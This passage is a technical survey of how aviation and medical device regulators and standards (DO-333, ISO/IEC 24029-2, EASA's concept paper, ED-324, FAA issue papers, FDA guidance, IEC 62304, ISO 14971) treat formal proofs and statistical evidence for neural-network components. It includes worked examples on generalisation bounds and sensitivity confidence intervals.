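The closest counterpart to DO-333 for learned components is ISO/IEC 24029-2, the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. This international standard, published in 2023, covers the use of formal methods to prove robustness. Its introduction distinguishes between demonstrating that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, for which statistics can be enough, and proving it, which requires formal analysis.

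The developer first builds a model that captures all possible behaviours of the system, then states a requirement mathematically, and finally applies a formal method. The method returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, which correspond to "holds", "violated" and "unknown" in neural network verification.

In ISO usage, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers who want to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs shall express a *stability property*, which describes how far the output stays the same when the inputs vary. They shall then define a *stability criterion* that specifies at least the input values, the output values and the expected property. The criterion has to establish whether the property holds throughout a domain, not just for a set of examples.

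Only a sound method can establish that, so the standard comes close to requiring soundness. But it does not define soundness, and its rules on stability do not require developers to justify the soundness of their method, whereas DO-333 does. Under those rules, developers "can" check a stability criterion with formal methods. A company could comply by using a verifier whose soundness nobody had examined.

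Some of the definitions also need correcting. The standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change, but adds a note that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the input change is informative. It defines model checking as the "formal expression of a theory", which might describe a model but doesn't describe a way of checking one. These errors matter because people might use the standard to settle what a manufacturer has proved.

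The standard is more useful where it distinguishes local from global properties. A local property covers only the inputs close to a given one. For example, the property might be that a network that correctly recognises a car in a photograph still does so when the image is rotated by up to five degrees. The guarantee does not extend to any other photograph. A global property covers all possible inputs. Developers can state one fairly easily when each input variable means something by itself, as in aircraft collision avoidance, but this is harder for images because a single pixel has no such meaning.

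The standard requires developers to describe a domain by clearly defined attributes. For face recognition, it suggests that faces measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and that more than 70% of the face is visible. A verifier can't turn even these examples into a set of pixel values, any more than it can "daylight, light rain, a paved runway".

ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract adopts them, and there is no clear sign that any aviation or medical authority requires this one. The joint ISO and IEC committee prepared it with the European standards committee on AI, which could help it become part of European rules. The US FDA keeps a list of recognised standards that device makers can use to support their applications. According to the trade magazine TechNation, the first AI document on the list was AAMI CR34971, on risk management for machine learning. Arnett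 (2026) reports that the FDA added another, AAMI CR515, on cybersecurity, in February 2026. Neither document is about formal proof.

### Which conditions a neural network can meet

DO-333 is therefore the only one of these standards with an explicit soundness rule, and a manufacturer might want to apply it to a learned component. Some of its conditions are easy to meet. A trained network is a formal model, since its weights and activation functions define its output exactly. Its equations assume exact real arithmetic, while an aircraft's processor rounds numbers, but DO-333 allows for assumptions of this kind if developers declare and justify them.

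Soundness of method is also achievable, since interval bounds, linear bounds, branch and bound, and exact encodings all have mathematical soundness arguments. Developers may not have to write every such argument by hand, because *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, which automatically checks the soundness of verification methods.

Random testing and sampling-based randomised smoothing do not meet DO-333's soundness condition, since both can indicate that a property holds when it does not. A manufacturer could still offer either as statistical evidence, but would have to justify it to the authority without relying on DO-333.

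Tool qualification looks laborious but possible. DO-330 is not limited to verifiers for conventional code, and proof checking is also available for neural networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites work on a certified proof checker. The manufacturer would have to keep to one version of the verifier, since changing the tool can require reassessing whether its qualification still applies.

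The difficulty of scaling formal methods to large models is a practical limit, but it does not breach the standards. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the agency's 2023 research with Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help assess the stability and robustness of learned components but that the tools need further development to handle larger ones. A verifier that returns "unknown" is still sound, although that result earns no credit.

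The transfer to neural networks starts to fail when developers must trace the implementation to its requirements. Brown and colleagues describe how proofs can demonstrate this traceability. A verifier can prove that a network satisfies its requirements if someone has written them down. But the developer would also have to prove that each item, in this case each weight, is necessary to satisfy some requirement, and developers can often delete many weights without changing the network's behaviour much.

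The need for a conservative formal statement is harder to meet, though how much harder depends on the network. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is a favourable case. It was originally a large table of the advice for each encounter, and engineers trained small networks to imitate the table. The inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so the input set X can be a set of ranges that contains every situation a requirement covers.

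Even for ACAS Xu, proofs cover only part of what the network should do. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers used Reluplex to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but that formal verification has not yet shown that the networks agree with the table over the whole input space. The requirement itself is clear, so the limitation is in the proofs.

For a network that has to find the runway in a camera image, the set R contains every image that the camera could take of a runway in the approved conditions, and nobody can write it down. A manufacturer could let X be the small neighbourhoods around 10,000 test photographs, but these leave out nearly all of R, so the formal statement is weaker than the requirement. It could instead let X contain every possible array of pixels. This X includes all of R, but also random noise and pictures of car parks, which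 contain no runway, so the property becomes false or meaningless.

A conservative statement would need a set between these extremes, large enough to contain all the real runway images and small enough for the property to be true. Engineers have no general way to define such a set. The difficulty also arises outside proofs. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean examined how to assure neural networks for aircraft, and Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* lists keeping a comprehensive description of the intended function among the challenges they investigated.

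A manufacturer can avoid the problem by writing a narrower requirement, for example that the network's answer for each of 10,000 listed photographs stay the same when no pixel changes by more than a stated amount. X can then match R exactly, and a sound verifier can prove the property. DO-333 allows this, because developers may formalise some requirements and handle the rest by conventional means. But the proof would earn certification credit only for that requirement, and the manufacturer would still need other evidence that the network can find runways it has not encountered before.

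## What aviation authorities ask of learned components

Neither EASA nor the FAA requires manufacturers to provide a formal proof of any property of a learned component. EASA comes closer, since it describes formal methods in its guidance as promising for one objective and as an example of what applicants will probably need for another. But applicants choose what evidence to provide, and the guidance is not yet a rule.

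The main European text is Issue 02 of the *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which EASA published in March 2024. Level 1 AI assists a person, and Level 2 AI works in a team with one. These levels are unrelated to the assurance levels A to E. EASA presents the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance, and does not promise approval to applicants who follow it.

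Its wording still matters because EASA can apply the paper to a real project through a *Certification Review Item*, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle a particular question. EASA has also started to turn the paper into rules. The terms of reference for that work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis.

### Objectives and anticipated means of compliance

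The concept paper distinguishes *objectives*, which are results the applicant should achieve, from *anticipated means of compliance*, which are methods EASA expects to accept. Five objectives relate most directly to proofs. Objectives labelled LM concern the learning process, and those labelled IMP concern implementing the trained model.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence EASA anticipates | Role of formal methods |
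|---|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set requirements for training, including acceptable levels of stability and robustness | Documented levels, with disturbances representative of the ODD | Not mentioned |
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds | Statistical learning theory or a large test set | Not mentioned |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability over the whole ODD | Verification cases, including edge and corner cases | Not mentioned |
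| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases, including adversarial ones | "Promising", but apparently limited to local evaluations |
| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion has not harmed the model's properties | Specific verification methods | An example of the methods EASA expects to be necessary |

None of the five objectives mentions formal methods or soundness. Formal methods appear only in the anticipated means of compliance and in explanatory text, so an applicant could propose another method without missing an objective. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

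Unlike DO-333, the five objectives do not require applicants to justify the soundness of a formal analysis. An applicant who submitted a verifier's results under LM-13 would have to convince EASA that the tool was trustworthy, but the objective does not specify what evidence would be enough.

### Stability over the whole design domain

EASA uses *stability* for a model's behaviour under small input disturbances, such as sensor noise. For a component with a numerical output, one way to write a stability requirement is

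|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ t for every x in the ODD and every disturbance Δ of size at most r.

Under LM-02, the applicant chooses the stability measure and the acceptable level t. But EASA expects the disturbances to be representative of the ODD, so the applicant can't choose r based on what the verifier can prove. If an altimeter can be wrong by 10 metres in normal service, a proof that covers errors of up to 2 metres does not meet the requirement.

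LM-12 then calls for the applicant to verify stability "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" (the constituent is roughly the model and its data processing). Taken literally, this means showing stability for every input x, which only a sound method can do when the inputs vary continuously. EASA anticipates weaker evidence, namely verification cases for nominal conditions, singular points, and edge and corner cases.

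EASA seems to use "covering" as test engineers do, to mean that a good selection of test cases reaches every part of the domain. A network could pass every such case, and its output could still jump sharply between two neighbouring inputs.

For a small network, a verifier could prove or disprove the literal claim. It would analyse two copies of the network together, one with input x and the other with input x + Δ, and bound the difference between their outputs for every x in the ODD and every permitted disturbance Δ. This doubles the number of ReLUs and input variables. For a camera network, the applicant would also need a mathematical description of every image in the ODD, which nobody has.

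### Robustness in adverse conditions

EASA calls formal methods promising under LM-13, which concerns *robustness*, or behaviour in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. This placement is odd because local proofs work well for small changes to each pixel, which EASA would class as a matter of stability. They work badly for fog, which changes the whole picture in ways that are hard to write as a set of inputs. EASA may have put the remark there because verification researchers usually call resistance to small disturbances "robustness".

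EASA adds that formal methods appear to be limited to local evaluations in current research. This is fair for image networks but too broad for networks with few inputs, since the Reluplex proofs about early ACAS Xu networks covered whole ranges of distance, angle and speed.

The concept paper also describes a more modest use of the same tools. An optimisation program can search for adversarial inputs, which make the network fail. Developers then add these inputs to the training data and retrain the network. The search does not have to be sound, and it does not prove that all such inputs have been found. Retraining also produces a new network, so a proof about the old one does not apply to it.

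### Generalisation bounds

LM-04 is the objective that asks most plainly for a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee is statistical. A model *generalises* if it performs about as well on new data as on the data its developers used. EASA defines the *generalisation gap* as

G = |E_out − E_in|,

where E_in is the model's error on the training data and E_out is its expected error in operation. A generalisation bound states that

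P(G < ε) > 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the random choice of training data. If ε and δ are both 0.01, there is a more than 99% chance of drawing training data for which the two error rates differ by less than one percentage point.

One classical bound depends on the *VC dimension* v, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the family can label in every possible way. With n training examples, the bound in the concept paper is

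G < √[(v log(2n/v) + log(1/δ)) / n].

More data makes the bound tighter, and a more flexible family makes it looser. With v = 10,000 (modest for a neural network), 180,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.45, so a network with no errors in training could still be wrong on 45% of inputs in service. To reduce the bound to one percentage point, the developer would need about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

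A separate test set gives much tighter error bounds because the developer does not train on it, so the bounds do not depend on the model's flexibility. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 23,000 independent test examples are enough for 99% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. EASA suggests bounds of this kind for now, although they require a large test set as well as a training set. Under LM-14, the applicant should then use test data to check its proposed bounds.

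Both bounds assume that the examples come independently from the same distribution as the inputs in service, and both describe an average, which can hide failures on rare inputs. A sound proof covers every input in its set, including rare ones, but does not show how often inputs from outside the set will occur.

LM-04 also sets no maximum for the gap. An applicant could report a bound of 45 percentage points, which would be quantifiable but of little use in the safety assessment.

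### Checks after conversion

Once training ends, engineers convert the trained model into an inference model that runs on the aircraft's hardware. Under IMP-06, the applicant should verify that the conversion has not adversely altered the properties the model is supposed to have. The applicant should first list those properties.

Of these five objectives, this is the one where EASA comes closest to demanding a proof. In the anticipated means of compliance, it expects "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary, allowing for agreed tolerances between the two models' outputs. But the "e.g." leaves room for other methods, and the explanatory text just before the objective lists running the same test data through both models and getting the same results as an alternative to formal methods. Applicants might therefore reach different conclusions about whether test data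 are enough, depending on which passage they read.

The applicant should also verify the stability and robustness of the inference model itself, under IMP-09 and IMP-10. EASA again expects a set of cases as evidence, but does not repeat its remark that formal methods are promising.

The ordinary software rules do require soundness when a developer relies on formal analysis. EASA expects existing guidance such as *AMC 20-115D* to be mostly enough for the code that runs the model, so a developer who claims credit for formal analysis of that code under DO-333 has to justify that the analysis is sound. A proof that the multiplication routine never writes outside its memory would therefore have to meet a stricter written standard than a proof that the network recognises a runway.

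### The rules that EASA is drafting

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications would form a general framework for AI in aviation, and rules for particular fields would follow.

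The proposal has not yet led to a rule. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as its date, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step.

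EASA describes the general framework in Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*. It lists structured processes for learning, verification of performance and robustness, and continuous monitoring in service. The framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out systems that keep learning during operation. The description does not mention formal proof.

In June, while the proposal was still pending, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper behind it and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also adds Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. EASA's announcement describes these additions but mentions no change to the objectives on stability, robustness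 or conversion.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports an admission that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, because it has too many possible inputs. EASA therefore aims to bound and manage the uncertainty, an approach that would affect the demand for proofs. The argument is convincing against testing, which handles inputs one at a time, but weaker against proof, since a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs in one calculation.

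The other idea is a *net safety benefit*. If an AI system can be shown to make operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A system that qualified would need less development evidence of every kind, so its developer would have less reason to produce an expensive proof.

In September 2026, EASA also presented its approach to other regulators in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The paper lists robustness testing, performance monitoring and data quality control among the evidence that a system works safely within its declared domain (EASA, 2026). It suggests that authorities ask how an applicant verified generalisation and robustness, but not whether the method was sound.

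### The draft industry standard and its ceiling

Manufacturers also need detailed methods that authorities will accept. ED-324/ARP6983, a draft standard from the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, would provide many of them. The committee's August 2025 presentation describes Draft 7. By then, the first ballot at SAE had produced about 1,800 comments, and the two organizations planned a second ballot for March 2026. The standard was still unpublished in early December 2026.

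The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, where developers train a model on examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It applies only up to assurance level C, so an applicant can't use it for a component that the safety assessment assigns level A or B. The committee says this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. A second issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

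The committee calls its approach performance-based, reasoning that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A component would meet its requirements if its errors stayed within agreed limits. Yet the same presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The two statements are consistent only if "correct" means meeting a performance requirement that already allows for some wrong outputs.

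A sound proof applies to a different kind of requirement, one that the component must meet for every input in a given set. Developers could still write such requirements under a performance-based standard, for example that a distance estimate must never be wrong by more than 50 metres, but they would have little reason to if a measured error rate were enough for approval.

The ceiling also affects where proofs would be most valuable. Level C normally goes with major failures, which may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. As a rough guide, a manufacturer needs three times that many hours without a failure to support the figure with 95% confidence. Rushby's example fleet, 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, would need the following times:

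| Failure class | Usual level | Allowed probability per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

These figures apply to aircraft functions, since an assurance level is not a failure rate, and they treat failures as random. They still show that flight trials and simulation can plausibly supply the evidence at level C but can't at levels A and B. At those two levels, a manufacturer needs some other reason to believe the component is correct, and proof is one of the few candidates. The standard's ceiling therefore excludes most of the cases in which a proof would add something that testing could not.

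The ceiling is still sensible. To admit level A components, the committee would have needed methods for assuring them, and nobody has yet shown how to prove that a camera network works throughout its ODD. But the ceiling may slow the development of such methods, because companies have less reason to pay for a qualified verifier when tests are enough for every product they can get approved this way.

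Learned components can still be used in critical functions despite the ceiling. Under ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, designers can give a component a lower level than the function it serves if an independent component protects against its errors. A level C network could then suggest a steering command, and a conventional level A program would check the command against fixed limits. Developers can write the checking program by hand, trace it to its requirements and prove it correct under DO-333. In that design, the most useful proof would be about the checking program.

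### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has not published a list of objectives like EASA's. It prefers to learn from particular applications, and it settles questions about them in *issue papers*, which record the problem, the FAA's position and the applicant's response. Collins Aerospace used this process for its small network that suggests cruising altitudes. Whether an applicant needs a sound proof therefore depends on the project.

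This lets the evidence fit the product. A manufacturer might offer a proof covering the full input ranges of a network with a few numerical inputs, and rely on tests and a backup system for a camera network. But outsiders rarely see issue papers, so the next manufacturer may not know what the FAA accepted.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (August 2024) sets out the agency's plans but is not a means of compliance. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the principle that developers should use existing standards where appropriate and possible, and on the difficulty of tracing parts of a neural network to requirements.

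Paul and colleagues, who work at GE, wrote their report for the FAA, which published it in July 2026. It does not constitute FAA policy. It develops an approach that the FAA and NASA are considering as the foundation for an alternative means of compliance, for software that the existing standards can't handle. A developer would argue that the product has three *Overarching Properties*:

- *Intent*: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, judged against what people want from it.
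- *Correctness*: the product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Neural network verifiers are mainly relevant to correctness. Intent concerns whether the written requirement captures what people meant, as does DO-333's rule on conservative statements. Innocuity replaces tracing code back to requirements, which developers can't do with trained weights.

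### A runway system at level A

Paul and colleagues had previously tried the approach on a level D example. For a harder test, they invented a system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a separate unit containing a filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images unlike the training data, and the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. A flight management computer compares the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. The team assumed level A because wrong steering could be catastrophic.

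The network and its data came from other researchers, who had recorded images of one runway in a flight simulator. They wanted to analyse the network with Marabou, a neural network verifier, so they kept it very small, shrinking each image to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels and using hidden layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons. They trained the version in the report on 179,327 images and tested it on 26,396.

The test results fall far short of what level A would need. The network's squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies, but 15.7 at night. Even if the network had made no mistakes and all 26,396 images were independent, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it errs on fewer than about one image in 8,800, which would not be enough for level A.

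Paul and colleagues report no proof about the network, although its creators made it small enough for a verifier to handle. They write the requirements and the hazard assessment in a formal language, the Semantic Application Design Language, which lets software assemble them into a safety argument once the evidence is available. This gives the requirements a precise structure but does not show that the network meets them.

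Their approach does not prescribe how to show that a step in the argument holds, so a developer could offer a sound proof, test results or something else. The team expects that it will be enough to check the trained network and the deployed version against an independent set of data that the developers have not used. The report has no counterpart to DO-333's rule that formal analysis must be sound, so a reviewer would have to raise the question of soundness.

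The main requirement meant to make the network robust would be hard to use with a verifier because it applies to the training data rather than the network's behaviour. The data must include all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions, but a network could train on all of these and still respond badly to some. A verifier would need a requirement on behaviour, for example that the estimated angle change by no more than one degree when the brightness changes by up to 10%. The team calls its requirement notional and does not assess its quality in the study.

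To argue for innocuity, developers list every way in which the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and for each one they write a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete and the requirements are sufficient, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. But Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove mathematically that such a list is complete for real-world systems of this kind. The argument is valid, but its most important premise, that the list is complete, has to rest on engineering judgement.

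The list includes a network giving a wrong answer for a normal image it has never seen. Nothing inside the network can detect this, so the team relies on the three cameras. The flight management computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This helps if the units make different mistakes. But if they all run the same network and the runway has markings absent from the training images, they could make similar mistakes and agree with one another.

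Paul and colleagues end the report by listing what they have not solved: how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to build the filter, how to test whether data represent complicated operating conditions, and how to give a neural network a failure probability like that of an ordinary sensor. Without that probability, an applicant could not complete the usual safety calculation for a level A function that depends on the network.

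## What medical device rules ask of learned components

For most medical AI, the main evidence is a measured error rate, and a rate of several per cent can be acceptable. In aviation, Paul and colleagues did not know how to assign a failure probability to a runway neural network.

Regulators in the United States and the European Union ask how well a device performs on patients, how its maker controls its risks and how carefully the maker developed the software. Neither jurisdiction requires a mathematical proof about a learned component. A maker may add one, but medicine has no counterpart to DO-333, which sets out when a proof counts as evidence.

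### What the FDA recommends

The main US text is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued as a draft in January 2025. For fiscal year 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of lower-priority documents. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, so the guidance was still a draft in October 2026.

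Even the final version will not be binding. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law. An AI device can also reach the market as substantially equivalent to a device that contains no AI, if it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

The FDA uses the legal definition of *validation*, which is objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. *Verification* is the narrower check that the output of one development stage meets that stage's requirements. A proof about a neural network is verification in this sense. It could support validation but not replace it, because it doesn't show that the device helps its intended patients.

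For a network that finds disease in scans, the recommended validation study goes roughly like this:

1. The maker fixes the study protocol in advance, including the sample size, the statistical analysis and the result that will count as success.
2. It collects test data that the developers have not seen, generally from hospitals that supplied no training data. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.
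3. It establishes the right answer for each case with a *reference standard*, such as the judgement of a panel of clinicians.
4. It runs the finished model and reports its performance, typically with 95% confidence intervals.
5. It breaks the results down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, type of disease, hospital and equipment.

According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the FDA mentions measures such as *sensitivity*, the share of diseased cases the device detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy cases it identifies as healthy.

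Testing on data from separate hospitals matters because a network can rely on something other than the disease and still score well. If all the diseased patients in the training data went through one scanner, the network may learn to recognise the scanner. The FDA also gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler. If the test images contain the same clue, the study will not expose the mistake. A robustness proof would not expose it either, since a network could rely on the ruler consistently.

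The FDA's draft recommends assessing the model's robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use, as appropriate to the risk. This passage sets no minimum perturbation radius and specifies no method. The word "sound" appears in the draft's advice on clinical studies, but there it describes a well-made validation plan.

A robustness proof would fit most naturally beside what the FDA calls a *precision study*, in which the maker measures the same patient repeatedly, with the same or different operators and devices, and reports how much the output varies. The agency notes that image classifiers can be sensitive to rotation, lighting and random noise, particularly when the picture is taken with a phone camera, as in apps that assess skin lesions.

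Even if an app gives the same answer for ten photographs a nurse takes of a mole, it could give a different answer for an eleventh. A sound verifier could prove that the answer stays the same for every photograph that differs from one of the ten by at most a stated amount in each pixel. But moving the phone slightly can change many pixels by more than that amount, so a precision study with repeated photographs would still be needed.

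Many devices advise a doctor, who makes the decision. For these, the FDA is often more interested in how the doctor and device perform together than in the device alone. In a *reader study*, doctors interpret scans with and without the device, and the maker compares the results. A network with excellent sensitivity could do badly in such a study if its false alarms led doctors to ignore it, and a proof about the network alone would not reveal this problem.

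### Older guidance and planned changes

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) covers all medical software and recommends no particular technique. The agency describes validation largely as building a "level of confidence" that the device meets its requirements, with more effort for riskier software. The document is still in use, except for its section on production and quality-system software, which a later FDA guidance document replaces.

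In its 2002 guidance, the FDA acknowledges that developers cannot test all possible inputs to any but the simplest programs, and that a test that finds no errors may simply have been superficial. It recommends a mixture of methods, including code inspections, static analysis (examining a program without running it) and tests, although these limits of testing would be a good reason to recommend proof. A formal proof could count as a static analysis, but the FDA does not make soundness a condition in its discussion of these methods.

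The FDA suggests *statistical testing* as an advanced supplement to ordinary testing of conventional software. In statistical testing, a program generates large numbers of random inputs that follow the expected pattern of use. For learned components, however, statistics have become the main evidence.

The closest thing to DO-330 in the 2002 guidance is a short passage on testing tools. It says that the tools should be of at least the same quality as the product, and that the maker should keep evidence that they suit their intended use. This advice would presumably cover a neural network verifier, but a maker could follow it by running the verifier on some sample problems, without justifying its mathematics.

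The guidance also shows why regulators worry about updates. The FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those cases, the defect came from a change made after the product's release.

Makers of learned components often want to retrain them on new data. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans for getting such changes authorised in advance. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan under the earlier December 2024 version of the guidance: the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

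A maker that has proved a property of its network would have to plan for retraining early, because the proof does not carry over to a retrained network. The plan could require each new version to pass a fresh run of the verifier along with its other tests. It would be wise to settle in the plan whether to hold back a version if the verifier returns "unknown", since that version might perform better on patients.

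The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices in August. According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Katten stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

### What 285 out of 300 means

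Suppose that a maker tests a network on scans from 300 patients who have a tumour, and the network detects 285 of the tumours. Its measured sensitivity is 285/300, or 95%. A different 300 patients would probably give a slightly different figure, so the maker also reports a confidence interval. One common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true sensitivity s that satisfies

|0.95 − s| ≤ 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/300).

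The square root is the standard deviation of the measured sensitivity when the true sensitivity is s. The measured value falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from s about 5% of the time. Solving for s gives an interval from 91.9% to 96.9%.

Whether this is good enough depends on the criterion the maker set beforehand. The network passes if the whole interval has to lie above 90%, but fails if it has to lie above 93%, even though the measured sensitivity is 95%. The maker would need about 630 diseased patients to meet the stricter criterion with the same measured sensitivity.

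Now suppose that the maker also has a robustness proof. For each of the 285 detected tumours, a sound verifier has shown that the network still reports a tumour after any change to the scan up to some radius r. The two results answer different questions:

| Question | 285 of 300 detected | Robustness proof for the 285 scans |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the network detect tumours in new patients? | About 92% to 97% of the time, if they resemble the study's patients | Not shown |
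| Were the network's answers right? | Yes in 285 cases and no in 15, according to the reference standard | Not shown |
| Could a change smaller than r hide one of the detected tumours? | Not shown | No, even if an attacker chooses the change |
| What does the result depend on? | Representative patients and a reliable reference standard | A sound verifier, and a deployed network that behaves like the proved one |

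A useless network can produce excellent results on each kind of evidence. A network that reports a tumour in every scan has 100% sensitivity, so the maker must also measure specificity. That network is also perfectly robust, as is one that never reports a tumour, because no change to the scan affects the answer. A verifier could even prove that one of the 15 missed tumours stays missed in every slightly altered version of the scan.

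The maker can also combine the two kinds of evidence. The verifier would probably not succeed on all 285 scans. If it succeeds on 240, then 80% of the 300 tumours are both detected and certified, with a Wilson interval of about 75% to 84%. The maker can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that for at least three quarters of similar new patients, the network would detect the tumour and keep detecting it under any change smaller than r. This claim needs both kinds of evidence, because the proofs cover all the small changes to each certified scan and the statistics extend the result to new patients.

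A network can have high overall sensitivity and still perform poorly on a subgroup of scans. Suppose that 20 of the 300 scans came from an older type of scanner, and the network missed 8 of the tumours in those scans and 7 in the other 280. The overall sensitivity is still 95%, but it is 97.5% on the newer scanners and only 60% on the older ones. With 20 cases, the interval for the older scanners runs from about 39% to 78%, so the study shows that there is a problem but not how large it is.

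The FDA recommends subgroup analysis for this reason, but it does not expect each subgroup to be large enough for a firm statistical conclusion unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. A hospital that still uses the old scanner might therefore learn little from the published results.

### Verification and risk control without a readable design

Makers of medical software usually follow two international standards together, neither of which requires formal proof. IEC 62304 covers how they develop the software, and ISO 14971 covers how they manage the device's risks.

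Under IEC 62304, developers write software requirements, break the software into units, verify the units and test the complete system. For software in Class C, the highest safety class, developers must also produce a detailed design for each unit and check that the design implements the architecture. They choose how to verify each unit, so a proof would be acceptable in principle.

A neural network satisfies parts of this easily. The code that multiplies the weights and inputs can have a detailed design, and it is well suited to the extra checks for Class C, which include memory overflows, uninitialised variables and behaviour at boundary values. But the weights determine whether the network finds the tumour, and the standard's checks on code do little to assess them. A maker could meet the requirements for every unit and still know almost nothing about how well the network finds tumours.

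IEC 62304 has a category, *software of unknown provenance* (SOUP), for software whose development the device maker can't examine. It includes off-the-shelf software and older software without adequate development records. For Class B and C devices, the maker must specify what it needs from the SOUP item, including its performance, and consider how the item's failure could contribute to harm. A network downloaded from another company would often count as SOUP, but one the maker trained itself for the device would not, even though its weights are just as hard to interpret.

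The SOUP rules are still a sensible model for both kinds of network because they treat the component as a closed box with stated requirements. Innolitics' *2002 FDA Guidance* (2002) suggests reading the FDA's validation guidance as a commentary on IEC 62304, but that guidance doesn't solve the problem either, because it recommends tracing source code back to the design specification, which developers cannot do for individual weights.

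The draft AI guidance puts more emphasis on how the network was developed. The FDA wants a description, including the architecture, training method and data, that is detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to "produce an equivalent model". This lets reviewers examine the development process, although the network's behaviour remains hard to explain. Someone who followed the description with a different random starting point would still get different weights.

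ISO 14971 defines *risk* as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The maker identifies hazards, estimates the risks and reduces those that are unacceptable. It should prefer a safer design to a protective measure, and a protective measure to a warning in the instructions. The maker must verify both that each measure is in place and that it works.

This process does not require readable source code, and a measured error rate fits it fairly well. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a tumour. At 95% sensitivity, the network misses about 5 of those tumours, with a confidence interval of 3 to 8. If a doctor also reads every scan and catches four in five of the tumours the network misses, about one remains undetected.

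This calculation is weakest where it relies on the doctor. Doctors who trust a device may look less carefully at scans it has cleared, and the tumours a network misses may be hard for anyone to see. The maker therefore has to test whether the doctor is an effective safeguard, which is another use for a reader study.

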